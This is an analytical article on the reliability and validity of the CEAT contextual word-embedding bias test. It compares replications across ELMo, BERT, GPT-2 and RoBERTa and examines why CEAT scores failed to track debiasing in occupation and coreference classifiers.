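Guo and Caliskan tested four older models: ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They ran two versions of each test, one with randomly drawn sentences and one with the same fixed set of sentences for all four models. Each cell below gives the random-sentence score, then the fixed-set score.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
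| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness (test 3) | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family (test 6) | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.11 / 0.24 | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.14 |

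They conclude that ELMo is the most biased overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2, although GPT-2 scores higher than GPT on test 6. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text explains this order. They tentatively attribute it to how much each model's vectors depend on context, with more dependence weakening the model's general associations. Ethayarajh had ranked ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 in the same order by how similar a word's vectors remain across sentences.

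The formula for d suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the gap between men's and women's names is 0.04, and differences between names that persist across sentences have a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group. If variation between sentences also has a standard deviation of 0.03, d is about 0.85. If that standard deviation is 0.12 instead, d is about 0.32 with the same gap. A highly contextual model could therefore score low because its embeddings vary more between sentences, not because its bias is small.

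The evidence for this explanation is thin, however, because it comes from four models that differ in too many ways for us to isolate one cause. Guo and Caliskan also summed all of ELMo's layers but used only the top layer of the other models, where vectors depend most on context, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. When Husse and Spitz added two newer models, OPT and BLOOM, they found no apparent relation between bias and dependence on context.

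On test 6, BERT scores 0.92 with random sentences and 0.41 with the fixed set, so its bias is "large" in one version and below "medium" in the other. The scores for ELMo, GPT and GPT-2 differ by no more than 0.08 between the two versions. Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between random and fixed sentences as low, which isn't true of BERT. Both BERT scores have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, and standard errors of about 0.004 are far too small to explain the gap of 0.51. Guo and Caliskan seem likely to have prepared the two sets differently in some other way, but they do not identify one.

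### Replications

Husse and Spitz wrote their own version of CEAT and compared its scores on six tests of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 with the original fixed-set scores. They wrote that the results "differ only marginally" and attributed the differences to randomness in the choice of comments. Of the 18 pairs of scores, 11 are within 0.16 of each other, but the other seven differ by between 0.22 and 0.67. BERT's score on a test of mental and physical illness fell from 0.40 to 0.02, and GPT-2's score on test 6 fell from 0.34 to 0.03.

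Two of GPT-2's scores changed sign, from −0.19 to 0.48 and from −0.14 to 0.30. Both tests compare the names of African American women with those of European American men, using stereotypes of each group as attributes. Husse and Spitz attribute the change to the handling of compound words. They kept "fried-chicken" whole, while the original study shortened it to "chicken".

Their detailed results suggest another cause, which is how they handled words that the model splits into pieces. They averaged the vectors of all the pieces, while Guo and Caliskan used only the last one. Husse and Spitz also tried the first piece and the last piece separately. On the first of the two tests, GPT-2 scored 1.17 with the first piece, 0.48 with the average and 0.00 with the last. The last piece also gave 0.00 on the second test, which is much closer to the original score. With the last piece, all six of BERT's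 scores were also within 0.16 of the originals, including the illness test, which rose from 0.02 to 0.32. These results contradict their statement that the choice of piece does not seem to matter. However, the choice of piece does not explain GPT-2's result on test 6, which was 0.02 or 0.03 whichever piece they used.

They also tested CEAT with templates instead of Reddit comments. Templates usually gave larger effects. On the first of the two tests about African American women, BERT scored 1.43 with templates and 0.54 with Reddit comments, while GPT-2 scored −0.53 with templates and 0.48 with comments. But ELMo scored higher with comments on seven of eight tests, including test 6, where it scored 1.43 with comments and 0.68 with templates.

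A later replication by Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, came much closer to the original results. They ran the ten standard tests on BERT, and every score was within about 0.03 of the original fixed-set score, including 0.398 on test 6. If they used the sentences that Guo and Caliskan released with their code, this mainly confirms the calculation and doesn't show that a new sample of comments would give the same answer.

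### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result. It is valid if it measures what its designers intend. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. The scores for BERT on test 6 show how this distinction applies to CEAT:

| How the researchers ran the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Guo and Caliskan, random sentences, 10,000 draws | 0.92 |
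| Guo and Caliskan, random sentences, 1,000 draws | 0.91 |
| Guo and Caliskan, fixed sentences | 0.41 |
| Doan and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Husse and Spitz, Reddit comments | 0.35 |
| Husse and Spitz, templates | 0.30 |
| Husse and Spitz, words such as "he" and "she" in place of names | 0.20 |
| Husse and Spitz, vectors for whole sentences | 0.18 |

CEAT is reliable when the procedure stays the same. With random sentences, a tenth as many draws gave almost the same score, and Doan and colleagues came very close to the fixed-set result. But reasonable changes in procedure move the score from 0.18 to 0.92, while the classifiers that Orgad and colleagues compared had scores only 0.07 apart. If they ran CEAT the same way on every classifier, the comparison is still fair, but a different procedure might have moved all the scores out of the "small" range.

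Repeating a test cannot show that it is valid, but one common check is whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Husse and Spitz compared CEAT with the template method that uses whole-sentence vectors. Across their eight tests, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.86 for ELMo but only 0.02 for BERT. On test 6, Doan and colleagues got 0.05 for BERT with the template method, compared with CEAT's 0.40. At least one of the methods must be a poor measure of BERT's associations, though it is unclear from these figures which one.

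Another check is to test associations that almost everyone shares, so Guo and Caliskan included a test of musical instruments and weapons. ELMo, BERT and GPT all gave the expected result. GPT-2 scored −0.27, which means that weapons were closer than instruments to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones. This is hard to believe, although the score was similar with 1,000 draws (−0.28) and with the fixed sentences (−0.21). With random sentences, GPT-2's scores were negative on seven of the ten standard tests.

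Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, measured GPT-2's associations using its next-word probabilities. They gave the model prompts such as "These words are associated: [TARGET] and", with a target word filled in, and recorded how likely each attribute word was to come next. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and used them in the WEAT formula in place of cosine similarities. All ten tests, including the one on instruments and weapons, went in the same direction as in humans. The method's pleasantness scores for 399 words also correlated with human ratings, at between 0.79 and 0.85 depending on the prompt.

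Hodel and colleagues chose their prompts partly by how well GPT-2's results matched human associations, so some of the agreement comes from that selection. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true strength of a language model's associations, so there is no final standard to test against. Still, the choice of prompts could hardly produce correlations this high if GPT-2 had not learned which words are pleasant. GPT-2's negative CEAT scores more likely arise because cosine similarity in the top layer misses associations that the model uses to predict the next word.

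## Classifiers that differ in bias but not in CEAT score

Orgad and colleagues partly avoided the problem of not knowing a model's true associations by changing the bias themselves. They trained classifiers on several versions of the same data and checked whether CEAT scores changed along with the classifiers' treatment of women and men.

### The experiment

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned every classifier from the same pre-trained RoBERTa, using either the original training data or a version they had altered to reduce gender bias.

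The researchers trained ten classifiers on each version of the data, each with a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In the occupation experiment, it also determined which biographies went into the test set. Each task had four versions of the data, so there were 40 occupation classifiers and 40 coreference systems.

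They altered the biographies in three ways:

- Scrubbing deletes first names and words that reveal gender. "Britney currently works on CNN's newest primetime show" loses its first word, and the next sentence loses its "She".
- Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men. If a dataset has 15 women and 85 men who are surgeons, subsampling keeps the 15 women and a random 15 of the men.
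- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repetition. It keeps all 85 men and repeats the women's biographies until there are 85 of those too, so the classifier sees each woman about six times.

For coreference they used two methods from Zhao and colleagues, separately and together:

- Anonymization replaces names with codes, so "Obama was re-elected" becomes "E2 was re-elected".
- Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of the training text with the genders swapped. A sentence about a sister who is taking a painting class stays in the data, and the same sentence about a brother joins it.

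Augmentation addresses an imbalance in OntoNotes, the training text for coreference. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. They combined the two methods because swapping only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would pair a man's name with "her".

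Scrubbing leaves many clues to gender in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and it was right 68.2% of the time. In scrubbed biographies of nurses, Orgad and colleagues found that "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" to men. They also found that "husband" was a strong clue, although they list it among the words that scrubbing removes. They may have used De-Arteaga and colleagues' shorter list, which omits "husband".

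### Occupation prediction

The table gives averages over the ten seeds, on the balanced test sets.

| Training data | CEAT | TPR gap, correlation | TPR gap, sum | FPR gap, sum | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.763 | 2.39 | 0.075 | 9.45 | 86.1% |
| Oversampled | 0.29 | 0.729 | 2.15 | 0.085 | 8.32 | 85.2% |
| Subsampled | 0.22 | 0.319 | 1.60 | 0.030 | 1.22 | 86.1% |
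| Scrubbed | 0.23 | 0.704 | 2.02 | 0.057 | 4.93 | 85.1% |

Subsampling had by far the largest effect on the predictions, and it did not reduce accuracy. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women fell from 0.763 to 0.319, so the classifiers' errors followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation much less closely. The sum of the gaps fell less, by a third, which lowered the average gap per occupation from 8.5 percentage points to 5.7. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to chance. If every occupation had 300 women and 300 men in the test set, and a perfectly fair classifier had an 80% chance of recognizing each person's occupation, random variation alone would produce a sum of about 0.7.

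Scrubbing nearly halved the sufficiency score but barely lowered the TPR gap correlation. Oversampling reduced the sum of TPR gaps but increased the sum of FPR gaps.

The CEAT scores reflect almost none of this. The subsampled classifiers average 0.22, the same as the classifiers trained on the original data. The oversampled classifiers score higher, at 0.29, but none of the three altered versions differs significantly from the original. A developer with only the CEAT scores would have no reason to choose subsampling over leaving the data unchanged.

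A lack of significance is weak evidence of no effect when there are only ten runs per condition. Cohen (1992) calculated in *A Power Primer* that an experiment needs 26 observations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two averages (0.8 standard deviations). So debiasing could have changed the CEAT score somewhat without producing a significant result. But subsampling changed the TPR gap correlation by more than four times its typical variation between runs. If it had changed the CEAT score even a third as much, relative to that score's own variation, ten runs per condition would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the change.

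### Coreference resolution

In coreference, the F1 difference is the F1 score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones.

| Training data | CEAT | F1 difference | TPR gap, correlation | TPR gap, sum | FPR gap, sum | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | 6.63 | 0.654 | 4.88 | 0.120 | 8.68 |
| Anonymized | 0.31 | 7.26 | 0.710 | 4.87 | 0.128 | 8.82 |
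| Augmented | 0.27 | 2.30 | 0.607 | 2.04 | 0.050 | 1.67 |
| Both | 0.25 | 2.42 | 0.627 | 2.01 | 0.049 | 1.56 |

Augmentation cut the F1 difference by about two thirds, and performance on ordinary OntoNotes text rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.2. The TPR gaps changed differently than in the occupation experiment. Their sum fell by more than half while their correlation with the share of women hardly changed, so the gaps became much smaller but still followed the stereotypes.

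Anonymization alone did not significantly reduce any of the extrinsic measures, and it significantly raised the TPR gap correlation. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar result with an older system. Anonymizing its training data narrowed the gap from 26.6 to 21.3 points on sentences that require world knowledge, but widened it from 13.5 to 16.1 points on the other sentences.

All three altered versions have significantly lower CEAT scores than the original, and the two with augmentation have the lowest. But anonymization lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.31 without making the systems any fairer. A developer who saw only the CEAT scores could not tell that the drop of 0.04 came with no improvement in fairness while the drop of 0.08 came with a large one.

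It is also odd that a difference of 0.04 was significant in coreference but a difference of 0.07 was not significant in occupation prediction. The two tasks had about the same number of runs, so CEAT scores probably varied more between runs for the occupation classifiers. Orgad and colleagues report this variation for their other measures but not for CEAT.

### Does a score below 0.5 mean no bias?

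Orgad and colleagues write that the coreference scores are below 0.5, "which implies no bias", and contrast this with the extrinsic measures. But under Cohen's labels, a score below 0.5 does not imply no bias. He defined 0.5 as a medium effect, "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and 0.2 as a small effect, noticeably smaller than medium but "not so small as to be trivial". All eight averages in the two tables are between 0.22 and 0.35, so they count as small effects.

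If the names' association scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.22 means that the average man's name is more strongly associated with careers than 59% of women's names. With a d of 0.35, the figure is 64%, and with no difference it would be 50%.

The reading also conflicts with other parts of the study. Orgad and colleagues say that CEAT detected bias in pre-trained RoBERTa, whose score of 0.49 is also below 0.5. They kept only runs with a p-value below 0.05, so CEAT's own test had rejected the hypothesis of no biased association in every run they analyzed.

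Other researchers treat such scores differently. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) reports a CEAT score below 0.5 for BERT when testing how it associates European and African American names with pleasantness. It describes this as a small association and suggests that the test may be missing the true scale of the bias. Doan and colleagues list a score of 0.4929 among the significant biases they found.

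A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that scores this low are not good evidence of bias beyond the words in the test, because a test with different names might not reproduce them. That does not mean the scores imply no bias.

CEAT detected a small stereotypical association in all the classifiers, but the size of that association was a poor indicator of how biased their predictions were.

### How closely CEAT follows the extrinsic measures

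Orgad and colleagues also compared CEAT with each extrinsic measure across individual classifiers, using R². R² is the share of the variation in one measure that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. Because it is the square of the Pearson correlation, it does not show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

| Extrinsic measure | R² with CEAT, occupations | R² with CEAT, coreference |
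|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | not used | 0.246 |
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| TPR gap, sum | 0.022 | 0.297 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.079 | 0.263 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Precision gap, sum | 0.000 | 0.268 |
| Independence | 0.050 | 0.355 |
| Separation | 0.046 | 0.261 |
| Sufficiency | 0.040 | 0.287 |

For occupations, no R² is above 0.08. With about 36 classifiers, R² would have to exceed roughly 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these relationships is distinguishable from zero. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. An R² of 0.042 means a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, and the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.5. Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, a newer relative of RoBERTa, and again found only weak relationships;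 the highest R² was 0.12.

In coreference, CEAT does much better. Apart from the measures that are themselves correlations, the values run from about 0.25 to 0.36. These correspond to correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, which Cohen would call large. But most of this probably comes from the contrast between systems trained with and without augmentation. Across the four averages in the coreference table, R² between CEAT and the F1 difference is 0.75. Across individual systems it is only 0.25, because both measures, and CEAT especially, vary between systems trained on the same data. A developer with a single system to assess is in the second situation. (The probe-based measure that Orgad and colleagues prefer, compression, has an R² of 0.82 with the F1 difference across individual systems.)

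They also report that CEAT's R² values in coreference fell to about 0.01 or less after they froze the encoders and retrained the heads on the original data. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. Freezing an encoder leaves its CEAT score unchanged, and after retraining, the systems with augmentation still had clearly smaller F1 differences than the others. The groups with lower CEAT scores therefore still had less extrinsic bias, which should have kept R² well above zero. An error in matching scores to systems could explain the low R² values, which deserve little weight.

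### What did change the score

Fine-tuning can change CEAT scores. Pre-trained RoBERTa scores 0.49 on test 6, and fine-tuning on the original data lowered the score to 0.35 for coreference and 0.22 for occupations. Both drops are larger than any difference in score between models trained on the original and altered data for the same task.

The trained classifiers had a TPR gap correlation of 0.763, which indicates gender bias, even though the CEAT effect size had dropped to 0.22. If CEAT measured bias, that drop would mean that training on biographies in which most nurses are women and most surgeons are men removed more than half of the model's gender bias.

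Orgad and colleagues also ran CEAT on a RoBERTa with random weights, which has learned nothing about gender. Its average score was 0.12, although this covers only the three of ten tests with a p-value below 0.05. Fine-tuning for occupation prediction thus brought the score closer to the untrained model's than to pre-trained RoBERTa's.

### One test and some missing runs

All of these results come from test 6, which Orgad and colleagues chose because it was the only one that detected bias in pre-trained RoBERTa. The choice was reasonable, since a score that starts near zero has little room to fall. But a score chosen for being high is also more likely to fall than to rise when the encoder changes for any reason, so part of the drop from 0.49 may have little to do with gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) also used tests 7 and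 8, which pair gender with the arts and either mathematics or science. Orgad and colleagues' results don't show whether those tests would have separated the occupation classifiers.

Their description of test 6 also reverses the usual roles, with career and family words as the targets and names as the attributes. The numerator of d is the same either way because it combines the same four average similarities. The denominator differs because it measures variation among the career and family words instead of among the names. If they calculated the scores this way, comparisons among their own classifiers are unaffected, but their 0.49 for RoBERTa is not directly comparable with Guo and Caliskan's 0.92 for BERT.

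The runs that Orgad and colleagues excluded could matter more. They dropped every run with a CEAT p-value of 0.05 or more, which removed 10% of the points in occupation prediction and 5% in coreference. With the usual 10,000 draws and a standard error of about 0.004, only runs scoring within 0.01 of zero would be dropped. One classifier in ten is unlikely to fall in such a narrow range, so they may have used fewer draws, which would widen it. Either way, the filter removed runs that CEAT scored as having little or no bias.

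In occupation prediction, 10% is about four of the 40 classifiers. If one came from each version of the data, putting them back would lower every average by only 0.02 or 0.03, which would change nothing important. But if all four came from the subsampled group and had scores near zero, that group's average would be 0.13 instead of 0.22, and CEAT would have detected some of the debiasing. Orgad and colleagues do not report which groups the removed runs came from.

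## Why the CEAT score stays still when the classifier changes

Orgad and colleagues trained one group of occupation classifiers on the original biographies and another on subsampled ones, and both groups had an average CEAT score of 0.22. Subsampling may have changed only the classification head, which CEAT does not use, or it may have changed the encoder in a way that CEAT's sentences, words or formula miss. A better association test could help only if the encoder changed.

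### Different heads on the same encoder

An intrinsic measure has the form I(g(X), Z), which does not include the head f. Two classifiers that share an encoder, f₁∘g and f₂∘g, therefore get the same score, apart from any randomness in the calculation. This holds whether X is a set of biographies or of Reddit comments.

Two classifier heads can still make different predictions from the same vectors. Suppose the encoder's vectors have only two numbers. The first is high if a biography sounds like a surgeon's, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. A woman surgeon has the vector (1, 1) and a man surgeon has (1, −1). One head multiplies these numbers by 2 and −1, adds the results, and predicts "surgeon" if the total is above 1.5. The total is 1 for the woman and 3 for the man, so the head predicts "surgeon" only for the man. Another head uses the weights 2 and 0 with the same threshold.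 Both totals are 2, so it predicts "surgeon" for both.

Orgad and colleagues tried this with real biographies. They left pre-trained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a linear head on its vectors, using five random seeds for each version of the data. The table gives the averages from their paper's appendix.

| Training data for the head | TPR gap, correlation | TPR gap, sum | FPR gap, sum | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
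|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.839 | 3.09 | 0.087 | 12.02 | 82.4% |
| Oversampled | 0.443 | 1.55 | 0.041 | 2.11 | 81.5% |
| Subsampled | 0.158 | 1.62 | 0.027 | 1.48 | 83.1% |
| Scrubbed | 0.814 | 3.15 | 0.112 | 13.80 | 80.7% |

(The main text gives a sufficiency score of 0.31 for subsampling instead of 1.48, but its other figures agree with the appendix.)

All four groups have the same CEAT score, 0.49, because they all use pre-trained RoBERTa. Subsampling cut the TPR gap correlation from 0.839 to 0.158 and nearly halved the sum of the gaps, but it did not change the encoder. A better association test could not have detected this difference, and neither could compression, the probe-based measure, which is 10.12 for all four groups.

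Oversampling also worked much better here than with fine-tuning, where it barely lowered the correlation. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training on the same few people many times encourages a model to learn correlations with gender. If so, a fine-tuned encoder has far more capacity to learn them than a single linear layer.

Other researchers retrain the head on purpose to make classifiers fairer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained image and text classifiers, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on data they had held back. In one task, they used BERT to detect toxic comments in data where toxicity correlates with mentions of race, gender or religion. Retraining greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served group when the held-back data had a better balance of groups than the training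 data, but it did not help when the balance was the same.

This works because ordinary training often gives the encoder the information needed for fair predictions, even when the head uses it poorly. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Its average accuracy was 94.6%, but its accuracy was only 26.8% for the combination of gender and hair color it classified worst. They then retrained only the last layer on 428 pictures that showed just hair, with equal numbers from each combination. On other hair-only pictures, accuracy for the worst combination was 86.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the change in test pictures rather than the new layer, but the frozen network could clearly represent blond hair in both women and men.

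### How much did the encoders change?

The main experiment changed both the encoder and the head, and the frozen-encoder results suggest that the head could account for much of the drop in the TPR gap correlation. Subsampling lowered that correlation by 0.68 with the encoder frozen and by 0.44 with fine-tuning. Like the CEAT score, compression did not change significantly in the fine-tuned encoders, at 3.57 with subsampling and 4.12 without. So the equal scores of 0.22, the most striking example of CEAT's failure, may be little evidence of a flaw specific to CEAT.

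Oversampling and scrubbing make a better test because they clearly changed the encoder. Compression was 8.52 after oversampling and 1.70 after scrubbing, so a probe could learn gender much more easily from the oversampled encoders than from the scrubbed ones. Neither method changed the CEAT score significantly.

Orgad and colleagues offer two explanations for why compression did better than CEAT, one about CEAT's texts and one about its words. Three more can be inferred from the methods but are not in their paper: CEAT may use vectors that the classifier doesn't, its formula may hide changes of scale, and the runs may have been too few to detect a change. A good explanation should also account for coreference, where the same test detected a difference between the original and altered training data.

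### Reddit comments instead of biographies

Orgad and colleagues calculated compression on the same texts as the extrinsic measures, but they calculated CEAT on Reddit comments. Fine-tuning on biographies might change how the encoder represents biographies without much changing how it represents Reddit comments.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning changed the relations among words in BERT's top layers much more for text from the task than for random Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and, separately, to find the answers to questions in a passage. They then ran the same 5,000 words or pieces of words through the original and each fine-tuned model, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within each model, and correlated the fine-tuned model's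 similarities with the original's. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had left the relations among the words unchanged, and a lower correlation means a larger change.

The choice of text can also change what a probe finds. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how well probes detect gender and other attributes using AUC. This is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random text from one group than to a random text from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On pairs of sentences that differ only in a word like "he" or "she", the AUC was close to 1. They also worked out the highest AUC a probe can reach when only a share α of the texts has any sign of gender:

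AUC = α²Φ(δ/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(δ/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here δ is the distance between the vectors for the two genders, relative to the spread within each, and Φ is the normal distribution function used in CEAT's p-value. The three terms are for pairs in which both texts, one text or neither has a sign of gender. If 30% of the texts have such a sign, the AUC cannot exceed 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, however large δ is. A probe can therefore give very different results for the same encoder on different texts. Hai and Li think this partly explains why intrinsic measures predict behavior poorly, since researchers usually calculate them on texts that all mention the attribute. CEAT's gender test is similar because every draw includes sixteen gendered names.

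But the mismatch between the training texts and CEAT's Reddit comments cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on biographies more than halved RoBERTa's CEAT score, so it changed the vectors for Reddit comments. The coreference systems were trained on OntoNotes rather than Reddit, and their CEAT scores still fell significantly when Orgad and colleagues altered the training data.

### Associations measured on job applications

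If the choice of text is the problem, associations measured on the task's own texts should change after debiasing. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*. They compared the larger version of BERT with one that other researchers had debiased through counterfactual augmentation. They fine-tuned both to predict which job applicants a recruitment system would shortlist, using 60,000 examples that combined a job description with a candidate's profile, including gender.

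They then calculated the cosine similarity between the top-layer vectors for the gender word and the job title in each text. For each job, this gives one distribution of similarities for "male" and one for "female". They compared the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D. To find D, take the share of each distribution that lies below a value, and find the largest difference between the two shares at any value. For example, if 60% of the similarities for "male" are below 0.5 but 34% of those for "female" are, and the difference is smaller at every other value, D is 0.26. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

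They also tested template sentences with BERT, and pairs of sentences such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." with Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They compared the basic Llama 2 model with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The table gives D between male and female terms.

| Model and texts | Original model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
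| BERT, applications for jobs in human resources (HR) | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT, applications for jobs as a plumber | 0.520 | 0.160 (not significant) |
| BERT, template sentences | 0.250 (not significant) | 0.150 (not significant) |
| Llama 2, stereotypically male jobs, both words in the second sentence | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2, stereotypically female jobs, both words in the second sentence | 0.258 | 0.151 |
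| Llama 2, stereotypically male jobs, words in different sentences | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2, stereotypically female jobs, words in different sentences | 0.049 (not significant) | 0.084 |

On the job applications, debiasing halved the difference between "male" and "female" in their similarity to "HR", and reduced the difference for "plumber" by more than two thirds. Most of the change came from "male". Its similarities to "HR" in the original and debiased models differed by a D of 0.455, compared with 0.156 for "female". For "plumber", D was 0.68 for "male" and 0.22 for "female". These results fit the explanation that CEAT missed changes because it used the wrong texts.

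They are weak evidence for it, though. In the original BERT, "female" was closer to "plumber" than "male" was, which is the opposite of the stereotype. D has no sign, so a drop in D looks like the same improvement whether the original association was stereotypical or reversed. Judging by their p-values, the plumber results also seem to come from only about 50 texts per gender. With so few, D has to reach 0.28 to be significant, so a D of 0.16 doesn't show that debiasing removed the difference.

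Each model also had only one original and one debiased version, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs. The chat version of Llama 2 differs from the base model in much more than gender bias, and one of its four differences grew. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues did not measure whether the debiased BERT shortlisted women and men more fairly. They leave the link between embeddings and task performance to future work.

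Most importantly, the study has no good comparison with unrelated texts. The template sentences come closest. D was not significant on them for either model, but with about 20 similarities per group, it would have had to reach 0.45 to be significant. The fall from 0.25 to 0.15 is proportionally not much smaller than the fall for HR. The study therefore shows that associations can change on a task's own texts, but not that they would have stayed the same on Reddit comments. Running CEAT again on Orgad and colleagues' classifiers, using sentences from the biographies, would be a more direct test.

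### Words that carry more than gender

Orgad and colleagues' other explanation is that CEAT measures more than gender. A word such as "lady" or "Sarah" also carries information about class, culture and formality, which is hard to separate from gender. Names can also suggest age and race, and Guo and Caliskan use them that way in other tests.

Schröder and colleagues say that each word for one group should have a counterpart that differs from it only in group membership, as "she" does from "he". "John" and "Amy" are not such a pair, because names can also suggest age and social class. This is less of a problem for CEAT because it compares averages. If the men's and women's names suggest a similar mix of ages and social classes, those influences cancel out of the difference between the averages. They still add to the spread among the names, which makes d smaller and a change in gender bias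 harder to detect.

The career and family words may be a bigger problem. None of the 32 words in test 6 is one of the 28 occupations, and the contrast between career and family has little to do with differences between occupations, since "nurse" and "surgeon" are both careers. An encoder could stop associating nurses with women and surgeons with men while men's names stayed closer to "salary" and women's names closer to "wedding".

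This might also explain why CEAT did better in coreference. Counterfactual augmentation stops OntoNotes from pairing job titles with men more often than with women, and that pairing is very close to an association between men and careers. Subsampling and oversampling instead correct the imbalance within each occupation. The biographies are all about people with jobs, so the original data probably did little to link careers with men.

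The explanation does not fit every result. Anonymization lowered the CEAT score in coreference, perhaps because it removed names from the training text. But scrubbing also removes first names, and it hardly changed the score for the occupation classifiers.

### Vectors that the classifier does not use

CEAT uses the vectors for individual words, while the occupation classifier's head receives only the vector for the special marker. In the top layer, the marker's vector depends on the word vectors from the layer below, not on those in the top layer. If Orgad and colleagues took their word vectors from the top layer, as Guo and Caliskan did, they measured vectors that have no influence on the prediction.

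Training still changes the word vectors, because an encoder applies the same parameters at every position in a text. But these changes are a by-product, so there is no reason for the word vectors to become less biased when the marker's vector does.

In coreference, the head works with the vectors for spans of words, such as "the physician". Debiasing therefore acts on the kind of vector CEAT measures, and CEAT's score did fall. Merchant and colleagues give some independent support with their finding that BERT's output layer is particularly sensitive to whether a task uses spans of words or the marker.

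This explanation has the advantage of accounting for the difference between the two tasks without relying on the details of the word lists. However, the tasks also differ in their training texts and debiasing methods, so we cannot tell which difference matters most. Fine-tuning on occupations did change the word vectors, since the CEAT score fell further from its pre-trained value in that task than in coreference.

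Compression had an advantage here that Orgad and colleagues do not mention. In both tasks, they trained its probe on the same kind of vector that the head used, which was the marker's vector for occupations and the vectors of occupation words for coreference. Training a probe on the occupation classifiers' word vectors would help test the explanation. If that probe found the same differences as the probe on the marker's vector, the choice of vector would not be why CEAT missed them.

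### Changes of scale

Because CEAT divides by the spread of the association scores, it can stay the same when all the scores shrink together. This would hide debiasing only if the differences among names of the same gender shrank in about the same proportion as the gap between men's and women's names.

Fine-tuning in general could have this effect, for instance by making all the vectors more alike, but it is hard to see why balancing the biographies would.

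*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) provides some evidence that fine-tuning does more than change the scale of embeddings. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on tasks such as identifying parts of speech and tracked clusters of examples with the same label. Fine-tuning moved the clusters away from each other in different directions and by different distances, "rather than simply scaling the points". But it largely preserved their relative positions, so a measure that depends on relative positions, such as d, would change little. The clusters represent labels such as "noun" or "verb", so neither finding is direct evidence about the associations of names.

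In the results on job applications, D fell after debiasing even though it ignores scale just as d does (multiplying every similarity by ten would leave it unchanged). Fine-tuning also lowered RoBERTa's CEAT score, which it could not have done by changing only the scale. The scale explanation is probably the weakest of the five, but it would be the easiest to check, by reporting the gap and the standard deviation separately for each classifier.

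### Too few runs to rule out a change

The last possibility is that the CEAT scores did change, but the experiment was too small to show it. Hai and Li describe the same problem with probes. They calculate the smallest share of texts with a sign of gender that would let a probe do detectably better than chance:

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (δ√n)

Here n is the number of test texts, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the false-positive rate and the chance of detection that the researcher wants. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ and z₂ add up to 2.49. With 100 texts and a δ of 8, near the bottom of the range that Hai and Li measured in language models, the threshold is about 6%. If a smaller share of the texts mentions gender, we can learn little about the model from a probe that finds nothing, and Hai and Li recommend calling the result "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

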